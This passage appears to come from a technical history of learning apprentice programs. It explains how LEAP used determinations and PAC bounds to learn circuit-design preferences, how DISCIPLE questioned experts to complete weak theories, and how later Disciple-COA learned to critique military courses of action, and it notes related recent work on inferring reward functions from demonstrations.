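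The designer may have wanted fewer transistors or a shorter delay. It is also possible that the designer compared nothing and always draws NOR gates out of habit. LEAP receives the same drawing in each case and proves it correct in the same way, but the three motives imply different choices later on. Suppose the next module has to compute `and(c, d)`. The two inverters and NOR gate from LEAP's new rule take seven transistors and two stages, against five transistors and two stages for an ordinary AND gate. If every stage is equally slow, the designer's choices would be:

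| Motive | (I1 or I2) and (I3 or I4) | c and d |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer transistors | NOR gates (9 against 15) | AND gate (5 against 7) |
| Shorter delay | NOR gates (2 stages against 4) | no preference (2 stages each) |
| Habit | NOR gates | NOR gate with inverters |

A program that guesses the wrong motive will still suggest correct circuits, but the designer will keep overriding them.

### Why preferences are harder to explain

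LEAP separates its implementation rules from its control rules, which it uses to choose among several correct constructions. A mistaken control rule can therefore lead to a wasteful circuit but not a faulty one.

Justifying a preference, unlike proving correctness, means comparing the designer's circuit with the alternatives. If the claim is that circuit *A* is the cheapest, the program has to show that

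cost(*A*) ≤ cost(*B*) for every correct alternative *B*

The three NOR gates fail this test. An NMOS designer can build the whole function with seven transistors, using a five-transistor compound gate followed by an inverter. A program could "prove" that the nine-transistor circuit was the smallest only if it didn't know about compound gates, and it would be wrong. The designer may have just wanted something smaller than VEXED's suggestion, without considering compound gates.

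The number of alternatives also grows because most are unfinished when the designer chooses, and each can be completed in several ways. Eight rules match the memory cell from Steinberg's session. If each left two modules to build, with five options for each module, there would be 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 designs to compare, and many of those would need further refinement. Every implementation rule that LEAP learns adds more alternatives, so a preference that was once justified may no longer be justified.

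Psychologists who study how people infer each other's motives face a similar difficulty. According to *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026), people have to identify alternative actions and work out their features before they can infer a motive from an action, but standard tests of models of this reasoning usually skip that step. The study used language models to generate a small set of alternatives suited to each situation.

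### Determinations

LEAP could not always compare even a short list of alternatives, because its theory of circuit cost was incomplete. Mahadevan addressed this by giving the program determinations. A determination is knowledge that some features fix the value of another, but not what that value is.

Davies and Russell developed the idea in *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* to explain when a single example justifies a conclusion. Suppose Bob and John both own a 1982 Ford Mustang with the same design and engine and in the same condition. If John's car is worth about $3,500, Bob's probably is too. But if John's car is red, nothing follows about the colour of Bob's. The two cars are equally similar in both arguments, so similarity alone cannot justify the first one. It is justified because we know that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year determine its value, and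 we know of no such connection with its colour. Knowing this is much weaker than knowing the price list, and we would still need the price of at least one such car to work out the $3,500 figure.

The standard example for the formal definition is nationality and language. Mahadevan and Tadepalli, in *Quantifying Prior Determination Knowledge Using the PAC Learning Model*, write Nationality(*x*, *y*) for "*x* has nationality *y*" and Language(*x*, *z*) for "*x* speaks language *z*". The determination

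Nationality(*x*, *y*) ≻ Language(*x*, *z*)

then means

∀*w*, *x* [∃*y* (Nationality(*w*, *y*) ∧ Nationality(*x*, *y*)) ⇒ ∀*z* (Language(*w*, *z*) ⇔ Language(*x*, *z*))]

In words, any two people who share a nationality speak exactly the same languages. Now suppose the program learns that John is American and speaks English. Any other American shares a nationality with John, so by the determination they speak the same languages, and English is one of them. One example has produced a general rule:

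∀*x* Nationality(*x*, US) ⇒ Language(*x*, English)

The determination is false as stated, because many Americans speak other languages or more than one. Davies and Russell's own version covered only native languages and excluded the Swiss.

The example of John, unlike that of Edgar's cup, gives the program information that its theory did not already contain. The determination is just as consistent with all Americans speaking Spanish, and the program needs the example to rule that out.

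Davies and Russell also thought determinations would be easier to get from experts than complete rules. A knowledge engineer could ask an expert which factors affect a decision, and the program could learn from cases how they affect it. A circuit designer who can't say exactly when NOR gates are better may still be able to say that the choice depends on the chip technology and the form of the function.

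### How LEAP used determinations

Mahadevan (1989), in *Using Determinations in EBL*, presented a technique called PED as a solution to the problem of incomplete theories. PED extends explanation-based learning to theories that contain determinations. Suppose the theory includes *P*(*x*, *y*) ≻ *Q*(*x*, *z*), and the program can prove from a training example that *P*(*A*, *B*) and *Q*(*A*, *C*) both hold. PED then adds the rule

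*P*(*x*, *B*) ⇒ *Q*(*x*, *C*)

to the domain theory, where it is available for later explanations.

Mahadevan and colleagues reported in 1993 that LEAP used PED to extend its theory of circuit cost and to learn control rules for ranking alternative ways to split up a module. An invented example shows how the first use could work. LEAP's theory defines a circuit's size as the total number of transistors in its gates, but doesn't give the number for each kind of gate. It does include the determination that a gate's type and technology fix that number. From one finished two-input NMOS NOR gate with three transistors, LEAP can therefore learn the rule that all such gates have three. After similar examples for the other gates, it can calculate that the two circuits have 9 and 15 transistors and explain the designer's choice by size.

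For a control rule, suppose the determination is that a function's form and the chip technology fix which of two constructions a designer should prefer. The designer's three NOR gates then yield a rule to prefer the NOR construction for every conjunction of two disjunctions in NMOS. The program doesn't need to compute any costs. The rule doesn't cover `and(c, d)`, which has a different form, so LEAP would need an example of that form before it could learn a preference. This is sensible, because the three motives lead to different choices there.

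LEAP could predict the designer's choices this way without identifying the motive, but only if the determination was true. Suppose the designer cares about delay in the few modules that limit the chip's overall speed, and about size everywhere else. The preference then also depends on where the module is in the chip. If the determination leaves this out, PED will generalize a choice made for speed into a rule that also covers modules where only size matters.

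### How many examples a determination saves

A single example is enough for one combination of the determining features, but the program needs examples of the other combinations to learn a complete preference. Mahadevan and Tadepalli calculated how many it needs using a mathematical model called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this model, the program receives randomly drawn examples of an unknown function and has to find a function that will probably be right on most future examples drawn in the same way.

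By a theorem of Balas Natarajan, the following number of examples is sufficient:

*m* = (1/*ε*) (*D* ln 2 + ln(1/*δ*))

- *ε* is the error, the largest acceptable share of future cases that the learned function gets wrong.
- *δ* is the confidence parameter, the largest acceptable probability that an unrepresentative sample leads to a worse function than that.
- *D* is the dimension, the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions consistent with what the program knows in advance.

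Suppose the unknown function answers the question "should this module use the NOR construction?" and could depend on any of 20 yes-or-no features of the module. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of features. Since each combination can have either answer, there are 2^1,048,576 possible functions, and *D* is 1,048,576. With *ε* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05,

*m* = 10 × (1,048,576 × 0.693 + 3.0) ≈ 7.3 million

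Now suppose the program has a determination that four particular features fix the answer. Only 2⁴ = 16 combinations matter, so *D* is 16 and

*m* = 10 × (16 × 0.693 + 3.0) ≈ 141

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but a program may need fewer. The first figure is larger than the number of combinations because random examples repeat. Even if the program could choose its examples, it would have to see most of the million combinations, because without prior knowledge the answer for one combination can't be used to infer the answer for any other. With the determination, 16 well-chosen examples would be enough to determine the answer for every combination.

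Knowing only that some four features determine the answer, without knowing which four, helps almost as much. There are 4,845 ways to choose four features out of 20, which raises *D* from 16 to about 28 and the number of examples needed to about 226. The program has to do more computation to search the possible sets of four, but the designer has little extra work.

For this reason Mahadevan and Tadepalli suggested that a program should ask an expert whether any attribute determines language before it asks what language a particular person speaks. Questions about particular cases are also more useful once the program has some determinations. They describe TSB, a program with a few dozen features arranged in a tree of determinations, which could ask for the answer to any case it constructed. TSB reached almost 100% accuracy, while ID3, an inductive program with no such knowledge, reached at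 most 75% on the same data.

### Weaker determinations

The nationality determination can give wrong results for dual nationals. Suppose Giuseppe and Isabella are Italian, and John and Lisa are American. If Giuseppe also becomes American, he shares a nationality with each of the others, so the determination implies that all four speak the same languages, even though Isabella and John have no nationality in common.

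One repair says that people speak the same languages only if they have exactly the same set of nationalities, but this removes most of the benefit. With 20 nationalities and five languages, the original determination has a dimension of at most 20 × 5 = 100, so about 723 examples are enough at the same *ε* and *δ*. The repaired version allows a separate answer for each of the 2²⁰ sets of nationalities. In a large enough population, its dimension is about 5.2 million, and the formula gives about 36 million examples.

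Another version requires only that people who share a nationality have at least one language in common. This is no better, even in a country where everyone has the same single nationality. All the inhabitants might speak English, but their other languages could be anything, so the program would have to learn those separately for each person.

One repair is to let each nationality have its own set of official languages, with dual nationals speaking the languages of both countries. This handles Giuseppe correctly and brings the dimension back to 100. In *On the Tractability of Learning from Incomplete Theories*, Mahadevan and Tadepalli (1988) found that this version and the original were the only two of the five they studied that a program could always learn in a reasonable time as the problem grew. They also found that determinations can tolerate a limited number of exceptions.

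An expert who says a choice "depends on timing" could mean any of these versions. Someone has to work out which one the expert means before the program can rely on the statement.

### Motives that are not on the list

All of these calculations assume that the program considers the correct function. If the designer's reason is missing from the list of features, the program may not consider that function.

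Suppose the designer uses NOR gates when the layout team has a tested NOR cell, and the program has no feature for this. Suppose also that this factor reverses the designer's choice in 30% of modules, in a way unrelated to the four listed features. Any function of those four features will then be wrong at least 30% of the time, so the program can't get its error down to 10%, even with far more than 141 examples.

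The program might detect a problem, because two modules with identical features would sometimes get different circuits, which contradicts the determination. The contradiction would show that a factor is missing, but not which one. If the tested cell was available throughout training, no contradiction would arise, and the learned rule would appear correct until the cell became unavailable.

Habit is especially hard to detect from conflicts between examples because it depends on the designer rather than the module, and one designer's examples may be entirely consistent. Conflicts appear only when the program pools examples from designers with different habits, much as DISCIPLE had to deal with experts who disagreed. Ranking the possible motives, as ODYSSEUS did with physicians, doesn't help if the real motive isn't among them.

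Mahadevan and Tadepalli showed that there are limits to whether a program can learn from examples which features matter. Suppose a function is too hard to learn from some weak starting knowledge, but learnable with an additional determination. If the program could feasibly learn that determination from the same weak knowledge, it could then learn the function too, which contradicts the assumption. So if a determination makes an otherwise infeasible problem feasible, the program cannot feasibly learn it from the same starting knowledge.

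Language models can suggest reasons that nobody listed in advance, but a good reason is not necessarily the expert's own. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou and Li (2025) had five language models write justifications for 100 decisions taken from Stack Overflow and GitHub. The models produced many arguments that the human experts had not mentioned. Between 64% and 69% of these were helpful, and about 2% to 3% were potentially misleading. The helpful arguments are useful to someone evaluating a decision. But if an argument played no part in the expert's decision, it can mislead an apprentice trying to predict the next one as much as a bad argument would, even if it is sound.

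### Recent work on inferring reasons from demonstrations

Robotics researchers have studied the same ambiguity in the kind of apprenticeship learning that Abbeel and Ng introduced, where a program infers a reward function from demonstrations. A person who guides a robot arm carrying a coffee mug across a table shows it one path, but many reward functions would favour that path. The person may have wanted the arm to avoid a laptop, stay close to another person, or both.

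*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model reads the instruction and marks which of the 19 numbers that describe the scene are relevant. During training, the program randomly changes the irrelevant numbers and penalizes the reward function if its output changes. Much like a determination, the marks specify which features determine the reward, and the program learns how from the demonstrations. An earlier method, which used the instruction only as an extra input, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform as well.

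The language model sometimes marked the wrong numbers. When the program deleted every number marked irrelevant, it performed poorly because it could never recover information it needed. With the penalty, the demonstrations could outweigh a mistaken mark. PED has no similar protection against mistakes, because it treats a determination as true.

Hwang and colleagues also tested vague instructions, such as "Stay away" with no object named. They had the language model compare the demonstration with a single default, the shortest path between the same two points, rather than with every alternative, and suggest reasons for the difference. Across six simple preferences, the model's suggestions included the intended instruction 76.4% of the time.

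Sometimes the demonstrator gives no instruction. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a person who keeps a cup upright but moves it past a laptop at a different distance each time. The distance may not matter to this person, or it may matter but be too much to attend to along with everything else. The demonstrations look the same either way. The paper's program measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation it would expect if people were paying attention to that feature and if they were not. It then names the features that people probably neglected and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account.

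In simulation, this recovered the true reward better than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm under three conditions. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about, the learned reward function improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. It got worse by 0.018 when people got no guidance, and by 0.016 when they only watched the robot's current attempt. People who watched the attempt often misidentified what the robot had failed to learn.

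These effects were small and depended on how the program used the new demonstrations. In the successful condition, it gave extra weight to the feature it had asked about. Without this weighting, the reward function got worse by 0.017 in that condition too. When the program applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The participants also knew all four goals of the task beforehand, and the robot always named the right feature.

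The robot can only ask about features it already has. Merker and colleagues assumed a list of candidate features, as did *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026). The latter studied how a robot should choose its questions once it has detected a neglected feature. In the simulations with extra objects on the table, Merker and colleagues also had a language model remove features that a typical person would consider irrelevant, including the distance to a fork. The robot would therefore never ask about the fork, even if a demonstrator had an unusual reason to keep the cup away from it.

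## How DISCIPLE questioned the expert to complete a weak theory

LEAP could prove that a circuit worked from a short list of logical laws, so it never had to ask designers about their circuits. Few subjects have such a complete theory. Gheorghe Tecuci and Yves Kodratoff developed DISCIPLE in the late 1980s for subjects like manufacturing, where a program may have descriptions of all the objects but no account of what the actions do. DISCIPLE got the missing knowledge by suggesting possible reasons for a step, then proposing similar steps, and having an expert user judge both.

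Tecuci later explained the motive in an introduction to Informatica's *Multistrategy Learning* (1993): in practice, a learner often has more than one example but too few for induction, and more background knowledge than induction needs but too little for a proof. Tecuci and Kodratoff had already noted in *Multi-Strategy Learning in Nonhomogeneous Domain Theories* (1989) that one theory may be complete in some places and weak in others. DISCIPLE used explanation-based learning where its theory was complete, and combined it with analogy and induction where the theory was weak.

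Their 1990 chapter, *Apprenticeship Learning in Imperfect Domain Theories*, compares these situations using a step from loudspeaker manufacturing. The expert has to attach a ring to a chassis, and does it with a glue called mowicoll:

```
to solve   ATTACH ring ON chassis
first      APPLY mowicoll ON ring
then       PRESS ring ON chassis
```

This is a problem reduction, like a refinement in VEXED. The program has to work out which other objects could replace the ring, the chassis and the mowicoll.

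### The rule from a complete theory

A complete theory includes models of the actions, which state what each action requires and what it achieves. Suppose the models for this step are, in simplified form:

```
APPLY z ON x
    requires   z is an adhesive, z is fluid, x is solid
    result     z is on x

PRESS x ON y
    requires   z is on x, z glues x, z glues y,
               y is solid, x partly fits y
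    result     x is attached to y
```

The program works backward from the goal, an attached ring. Pressing achieves the goal if its five requirements hold. The first of these, glue on the ring, is the result of the APPLY action, so the program replaces it with the three requirements of APPLY. This leaves seven conditions:

```
IF    x is solid
      y is solid
      x partly fits y
      z is an adhesive
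      z is fluid
      z glues x
      z glues y
THEN  to ATTACH x ON y,
      APPLY z ON x and PRESS x ON y
```

The proof does not use the price of mowicoll or the colour of the ring, so the program drops them. It needs one example and no questions, as LEAP did with the NOR gates.

### Finding reasons without a proof

A weak theory lacks the two action models. The program may have a record that mowicoll glues the ring, but nothing in the theory connects gluing with attaching, so it cannot prove that the step works.

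DISCIPLE instead looks for relations between the objects in the step and asks the expert which of them justify it. Suppose it finds three:

| Relation | Is it a reason for the step? |
|---|---|
| mowicoll glues the ring | yes |
| mowicoll glues the chassis | yes |
| the ring and the chassis are both loudspeaker parts | no |

All three statements are true, so the expert judges only whether they are relevant. With a complete theory, the proof would have shown whether they were relevant.

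The two accepted relations become the explanation of the step. *The Central Role of Explanations in DISCIPLE* (Kodratoff and Tecuci, 1989) describes such explanations as "(almost) sufficient conditions" for applying the step. They are only almost sufficient because an expert can confirm that the glue sticks to both parts while taking for granted that the parts fit together.

By questioning the expert, DISCIPLE could also learn the expert's reasons more directly than LEAP could, but it still learned only why the step works. If neoprene would have held the ring just as well, the two relations don't explain why the expert chose mowicoll.

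### Learning from accepted and rejected cases

DISCIPLE uses the expert's answers to set the lower and upper bounds of a version space. The lower bound is the most specific rule, which covers only the ring, the chassis and mowicoll. The upper bound requires the two accepted relations but allows any objects. It is almost certainly too general, and DISCIPLE uses it to find new cases to ask the expert about.

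DISCIPLE searches its theory for other objects with the same pattern of relations. *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods* (Danyluk, 1989) gives an example from a closely related loudspeaker step. The theory records that neoprene glues both a centering device and a chassis assembly, so the program can propose attaching the centering device to the chassis assembly by applying neoprene and pressing. The expert accepts this, and the program expands the lower bound to cover both cases. It compares the objects with matching roles, such as mowicoll and neoprene, and keeps the features they share.

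Next the program proposes attaching the ring to the chassis with adhesive tape. The tape sticks to both parts, so the upper bound covers it, but the expert rejects the proposal because tape isn't fluid. The program adds this condition to the upper bound. With some plausible descriptions of the objects, the bounds change as follows:

| Stage | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| After the first answers | *x* is the ring, *y* is the chassis and *z* is mowicoll; *z* glues *x* and *y* | *x*, *y* and *z* are anything; *z* glues *x* and *y* |
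| After the expert accepts neoprene | *x* and *y* are solid loudspeaker parts; *z* is a fluid adhesive; *z* glues *x* and *y* | *x*, *y* and *z* are anything; *z* glues *x* and *y* |
| After the expert rejects tape | *x* and *y* are solid loudspeaker parts; *z* is a fluid adhesive; *z* glues *x* and *y* | *x* and *y* are anything; *z* is fluid; *z* glues *x* and *y* |

After the neoprene case, the lower bound has six conditions that the upper bound lacks: *x* and *y* must each be solid and part of a loudspeaker, and *z* must be fluid and an adhesive. If the correct rule may include or omit each condition, 2⁶ = 64 rules remain. The tape meets every condition except fluidity, so only the 32 rules that require *z* to be fluid exclude it.

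Here the program could have worked out the reason for the rejection by itself, but it often can't, because a rejected case may differ from the accepted ones in several ways. Suppose mowicoll and neoprene both also come in tins, while the tape comes on a roll. There are then seven optional conditions and 128 possible rules. Rejecting the tape eliminates only the 32 rules that require neither a fluid nor a tin, so 96 remain. If the expert explains that the tape is unsuitable because it isn't fluid, only 64 remain. The program can later ask about a glue in a tube to find out whether the tin matters.

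DISCIPLE can use the rule before the two bounds meet. If a new problem satisfies the lower bound, it resembles the cases the expert has accepted, so the program has good grounds to apply the rule. If it satisfies only the upper bound, the step is plausible, but the program should check with the expert. A profile of Tecuci in Informatica described such version spaces as a way to represent uncertainty with symbols, without assigning a probability to each rule.

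In this example, the lower bound contains six of the seven conditions from the complete theory, plus an unnecessary restriction to loudspeaker parts. The missing condition is that *x* partly fits *y*, so both bounds would allow someone to glue a large ring to a chassis that is too small for it. The program would have no reason to ask about such a case because even the lower bound covers it. It would learn about fit only if the expert happened to notice the mistake and explained it.

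### How the answers enlarge the theory

The expert's answers also fill some of the gaps in the domain theory. Kodratoff and Tecuci had presented this in 1987 as a main purpose of their method, since even an incomplete theory is enough for a program to ask useful questions. For example, the theory may include the fact that tape is an adhesive but not whether it is fluid. If the expert rejects tape because it is not fluid, the program can add that fact to its description of tape and use it in a different problem, such as choosing a material to fill a narrow gap.

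DISCIPLE could reuse the expert's answer about the tape because its learning system and its problem solver shared one knowledge base. A program that stored only the finished rule would have to ask again. Answering such questions is also easier for the expert than listing everything there is to know about tape, because each question concerns a fact that affects a particular step.

### Completing a proof with missing parts

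An incomplete theory lies between these two extremes. It has some of the knowledge that a proof requires. DISCIPLE uses this knowledge to sketch the proof, asks the expert to confirm the gaps, and learns the missing action model.

Suppose the theory includes the model of APPLY but not the model of PRESS. The program can then sketch the following argument:

1. Applying mowicoll to the ring leaves mowicoll on the ring. This follows from the model of APPLY.
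2. Mowicoll glues both the ring and the chassis. The theory contains these facts.
3. Pressing the ring onto the chassis therefore attaches it. Nothing in the theory supports this inference.

The expert has to judge only the third point. If the expert confirms it, the program has a complete explanation for this example. It can then find the general conditions for pressing by proposing other cases, much as it does with a weak theory.

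DISCIPLE needs to ask fewer questions, however, because the proved part of the argument already has general conditions. The model of APPLY requires *z* to be a fluid adhesive and *x* to be solid, so the program does not need to ask about tape. It can concentrate on asking what PRESS requires, including whether the parts have to fit.

DISCIPLE now has a rule for attaching objects and a model of PRESS that it can use in other proofs. For example, if an expert later attaches a label by applying glue and pressing, the program may be able to explain the step without asking anything. As its theory becomes more complete, DISCIPLE can rely more on proof and ask fewer questions.

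But a mistake in an action model can do more damage than a mistake in a single rule. If the learned model of PRESS omits the condition about fit, every later proof that uses PRESS will omit it too. The program will also have fewer chances to find the mistake, because it doesn't ask the expert about steps it can prove.

### Trials in chemistry and with a door

Tecuci and Kodratoff's chapter also applies the methods to chemistry and to opening a door. These trials, like the loudspeaker example, are demonstrations. The chapter reports no accuracy figures, so it is unclear how often the rules would have been right on new problems or how much they depended on the choice of examples.

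The range of subjects makes it less likely that the method relied on something specific to glue. In both trials, the knowledge is easier to test on particular cases than to state in full. Most people can tell whether a certain door will open if someone turns the handle and pushes, but few could list all the conditions in advance: the door is unlocked, nothing is behind it, and it opens away from the person.

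### Whether overgeneralizing is useful

Kodratoff and Tecuci had made a stronger claim in 1987, that overgeneralization is harmless and even "useful and necessary" when a program interacts with a user. This contradicts the usual advice, which LEAP followed, to generalize no further than the evidence allows.

Questioning is useful because an expert at work mostly takes correct steps. A program that only watches therefore collects mostly positive examples, which can broaden the lower bound, but only a negative example can narrow the upper bound. A competent technician wouldn't attach the ring with unsuitable tape just to show that it doesn't work, but DISCIPLE can get this negative example by proposing the tape itself.

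Such mistakes can reveal what is missing from an explanation. Suppose a chemist tells the program that hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide react to form a salt and water, and confirms that this happens because one is an acid and the other a base. The program generalizes this to all acids and bases and proposes that hydrochloric acid and ammonia also form a salt and water. The chemist rejects this, because these two form a salt, ammonium chloride, but no water. The explanation was missing the hydroxide, which the chemist may not have thought to mention until the program proposed a base without it.

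Overgeneralization is harmless only if the program asks before it acts and the expert notices the error. The expert can reject a proposal to use the wrong glue in a few seconds, but using that glue on a production line could ruin a batch of loudspeakers. An expert who has just approved ten sensible proposals may approve the eleventh without reading it carefully.

The claim that overgeneralization is necessary is harder to defend. De Raedt and Bruynooghe, in *Towards Friendly Concept-Learners*, took nearly the opposite approach with CLINT, a program intended as a component for learning apprentices. CLINT starts with the most specific rule it can express for an example and tries to remove a few conditions at a time. Before accepting a broader rule, it constructs a case that only the broader rule covers and asks the user whether it is a correct example. CLINT can therefore collect negative examples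 too, while staying close to what the user has already approved.

CLINT overgeneralized in the session De Raedt and Bruynooghe published. The user wanted to teach it when two objects have the same colour, and began with a table and a block that did. CLINT's first language for rules could describe each object's type but couldn't compare colours. CLINT asked the user about two more pairs, which also happened to match, and concluded that any two objects have the same colour.

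The user then pointed out a table and a block with different colours. CLINT asked two questions to locate the error, withdrew the rule, and moved on to more expressive languages until it found one that could separate the two pairs. Its new starting rule required the colours to be equal, but it also required the first object to be a table, the second to be a block, and the first to weigh less than the second. CLINT asked five more questions to eliminate the irrelevant conditions and arrived at the correct rule. The session took nine questions and about 50 seconds of computing time.

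CLINT generalized cautiously but still made the error because its language lacked the relevant relation, just as DISCIPLE's bounds lacked the condition about fit. CLINT recovered because it could withdraw the rule and change the language. De Raedt and Bruynooghe listed DISCIPLE's lack of error recovery among its problems, along with its restricted version space and limited explanations. This lack of recovery weakens the claim that an expert's corrections make overgeneralization harmless, since some corrections arrive only after the program has finished learning the rule.

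When CLINT withdraws a faulty rule that it has used to learn others, it has to check those as well, which may take a lot of work. De Raedt and Bruynooghe therefore advised users to test each concept thoroughly before teaching the next.

### The burden on the expert

Danyluk compared DISCIPLE with three other systems that learned missing rules and found that DISCIPLE relied heavily on its user to propose and verify new rules. According to the survey, constant supervision keeps the program from wasting time on irrelevant examples and ensures that the rules are correct, but "places a heavy burden on the teacher".

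In the ring example, the expert judged three relations and two proposed cases and explained one rejection, giving six answers for one rule. At that rate, a knowledge base of 1,000 rules would need about 6,000 answers, or roughly 50 hours at 30 seconds each. This is far less than the person-years that Davis reported for building a knowledge base by hand, although real rules may well need more questions than this short example.

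The interruptions may be a bigger problem than the total time. A LEAP user draws a circuit and carries on, whereas a DISCIPLE user has to stop and consider whether neoprene would hold a centering device. But the DISCIPLE user judges particular cases and doesn't have to write a general rule, which was the hard part of working with TEIRESIAS.

Danyluk's statement that supervision assures correctness also needs qualifying. It holds if the expert answers correctly and the proposed cases reveal every missing condition. The oversized ring satisfies both bounds, so an expert could answer all six questions correctly and still get a faulty rule.

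### Reasons beyond the program's search

Tecuci and Kodratoff acknowledged that DISCIPLE's search for explanations was shallow. It looked for fairly direct connections between the objects in a step, but an expert's reason can be much less direct. For instance, the expert may use mowicoll because another glue gives off a solvent that dissolves the lacquer coating a membrane attached to the chassis. Each of these relations might be in the theory, but the program would have to follow the whole chain to suggest it as a reason.

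Searching further quickly becomes impractical. If every object has 10 relations to other objects, there are up to 10 chains of one relation from any object, 100 of two and 10,000 of four. Most of these are irrelevant, and the expert would have to reject them. A shallow search avoids this, but it favours reasons that are easy to find. If the expert agrees that mowicoll glues both parts, which is true and relevant, the program may never learn about the lacquer.

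DISCIPLE depended on the expert's answers being correct, which Tecuci and Kodratoff counted as another weakness. Suppose the expert approves the tape by mistake. The lower bound then expands to include adhesives that aren't fluid. If the expert later rejects the same tape for the same job, no rule can fit both answers. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, but the program can't determine which answer to discard. If the tape never comes up again, no contradiction arises to reveal the mistake.

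### Experts who disagree

Two experts can produce the same kind of contradiction without either making a careless mistake. For example, one may accept neoprene for the centering device while the other rejects it. DISCIPLE handled such disagreements by learning two separate rules. This preserved both experts' knowledge, whereas combining their answers in one version space would have left it empty.

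Separate rules are reasonable if the experts have different but equally good methods. Each rule then records one way to do the job, as VEXED's rules recorded alternative ways to build a circuit. When the rules lead to different steps, the program still has to choose between them, and the rules give it no basis for choosing.

Often, though, a disagreement suggests that the rule is missing a condition. Suppose the expert who rejects neoprene makes loudspeakers for hot environments and knows that the bond will soften there, while the other makes them for living rooms. It would be best to have a single rule with a condition about temperature. With two separate rules, the program could recommend neoprene for a loudspeaker in a hot car because the living-room expert had approved it. To find the missing condition, someone would have to show each expert the other's answer and ask why they differ.

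## How subject-matter experts taught later versions of DISCIPLE

Tecuci continued this work at George Mason University in Virginia, where DISCIPLE became a series of tools for subject-matter experts, people who know a domain but have no training in programming or building knowledge bases. His proposal to DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, described teams of these experts building large knowledge bases within months. Each expert would teach a personal copy of the program, much as they would teach a human apprentice. DARPA supported the group through two programmes, High Performance Knowledge Bases (1997 to 1999) and Rapid Knowledge Formation, under which the group worked from 2000 to 2003. The evaluations produced the kind of figures that the loudspeaker trials lacked.

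### An imported vocabulary

The later versions still learned a rule by setting a lower and an upper bound and having an expert judge new cases, but they needed much more background knowledge because a battle plan involves more kinds of object than a loudspeaker does. This knowledge was an ontology, a structured vocabulary that arranges the objects in a domain from general to specific and records which features each kind can have. DISCIPLE generalizes by moving up this hierarchy, for instance from a particular company to mechanized infantry units, then to military units.

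Disciple-COA evaluated military courses of action (COAs), which are preliminary outlines of how a unit might carry out a mission. A commander's staff usually drafts several, and the program looked for the strengths and weaknesses of each according to the US Army's principles of war, which include surprise, mass and security. The group imported most of the program's ontology from a vocabulary that the companies Teknowledge and Cycorp had built with CYC, a very large general knowledge base. The group translated this vocabulary into DISCIPLE's language and added missing terms.

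Experts wrote out their reasoning as task reductions, the group's name for problem reduction. An expert starts with a broad task, such as assessing a plan's security, and writes a relevant question in plain English. The answer leads to a narrower task, and the expert continues this way until they have enough information to reach a verdict. The program learns one rule from each step.

### From one enemy unit to a general rule

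One step from the assessment of a plan called COA411 appears in detail in a paper by Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues, *Rapid Development of a High Performance Knowledge Base for Course of Action*. The expert wants to know whether the plan counters enemy reconnaissance. In simplified form, the step is:

```
task       assess security with respect to countering
           enemy reconnaissance, in plan COA411
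question   Is an enemy reconnaissance unit present?
answer     Yes, RED-CSOP1, which is performing the
           reconnaissance action SCREEN1
new task   assess security when enemy reconnaissance
           is present, for RED-CSOP1 and SCREEN1
```

The program cannot understand the English sentences, although it recognizes names like RED-CSOP1. It needs an explanation in its own vocabulary, which in this case consists of three facts:

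- RED-CSOP1 belongs to the red side.
- RED-CSOP1 has the task SCREEN1.
- SCREEN1 is an intelligence-collection task.

All this is already in the expert's answer, but the expert cannot be expected to write it in DISCIPLE's formal language, which has a strict syntax and many hundreds of names for objects and features. Tecuci and colleagues wrote that experts "cannot formulate correct explanations". But an expert can give a hint by pointing to an object the explanation should mention. The program then looks for rules about similar tasks, uses their explanations as models for new ones, and lists the most plausible candidates for the expert to choose from.

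So the experts recognized explanations but did not supply them unaided. As with the lacquer in the loudspeaker example, the program could miss a reason that it was unable to propose. For instance, if the ontology has no relation for what a unit can observe, an officer who worries that RED-CSOP1 can observe the brigade's road may settle for the three facts above.

From the example and its explanation, the program sets these bounds:

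| Part of the rule | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | COA411 | any course of action |
| Unit | RED-CSOP1 | any deployable modern military unit |
| Action | SCREEN1 | any intelligence-collection task |

Both bounds also require the unit to belong to the red side and to have the action as its task.

The program calculates the upper bound from the ontology. The unit must be able to fill the "unit" slot in the new task, owe allegiance to a side, and have a task of its own. The ontology lists the kinds of object that meet each requirement, and the kind that meets all three is a deployable modern military unit. The bound keeps the program from proposing, for example, a hill as an enemy reconnaissance unit.

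In *Disciple-COA*, Boicu, Tecuci and colleagues show the same rule after further training. The program applied the rule to another plan, COA421, and the expert accepted the result, so the program widened the rule's lower bound. The bound now covers any mechanized infantry unit on a screening task, and the program can treat such cases as routine.

In the next step of the assessment, the expert checks whether the plan destroys the reconnaissance unit. COA411 does, which counts as a strength. COA421 does not, so the expert concludes that it has a weakness in security. Here the reason is that something is missing from the plan, which no relation between the objects in the plan can express. The learned rule therefore has an extra "except-when" condition, which stops the program from reporting a weakness when some task in the plan destroys the unit. Without this condition, the program would also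 report a weakness in COA411.

The later versions could also recover from some errors, which De Raedt and Bruynooghe had found the earlier DISCIPLE could not do. They could now broaden or narrow either bound. If a case inside the lower bound was wrong, the program could keep the rule and record the case as an exception. Tecuci's proposal treated exceptions as a likely sign that the ontology lacked a term for telling good cases from bad ones. In the loudspeaker example, a ring too large for its chassis would be such an exception and could prompt the expert to tell the program about fit.

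### Scores against three rival critics

The High Performance Knowledge Bases programme tested whether developers could build and update large knowledge bases quickly. In one challenge, an earlier version of DISCIPLE learned to plan how a convoy could get past obstacles such as minefields and damaged bridges. Its knowledge base grew by 72% during 17 days of evaluation, and DISCIPLE got the best scores among the competing teams. But a knowledge engineer taught it, working from military manuals and an expert's sample solutions.

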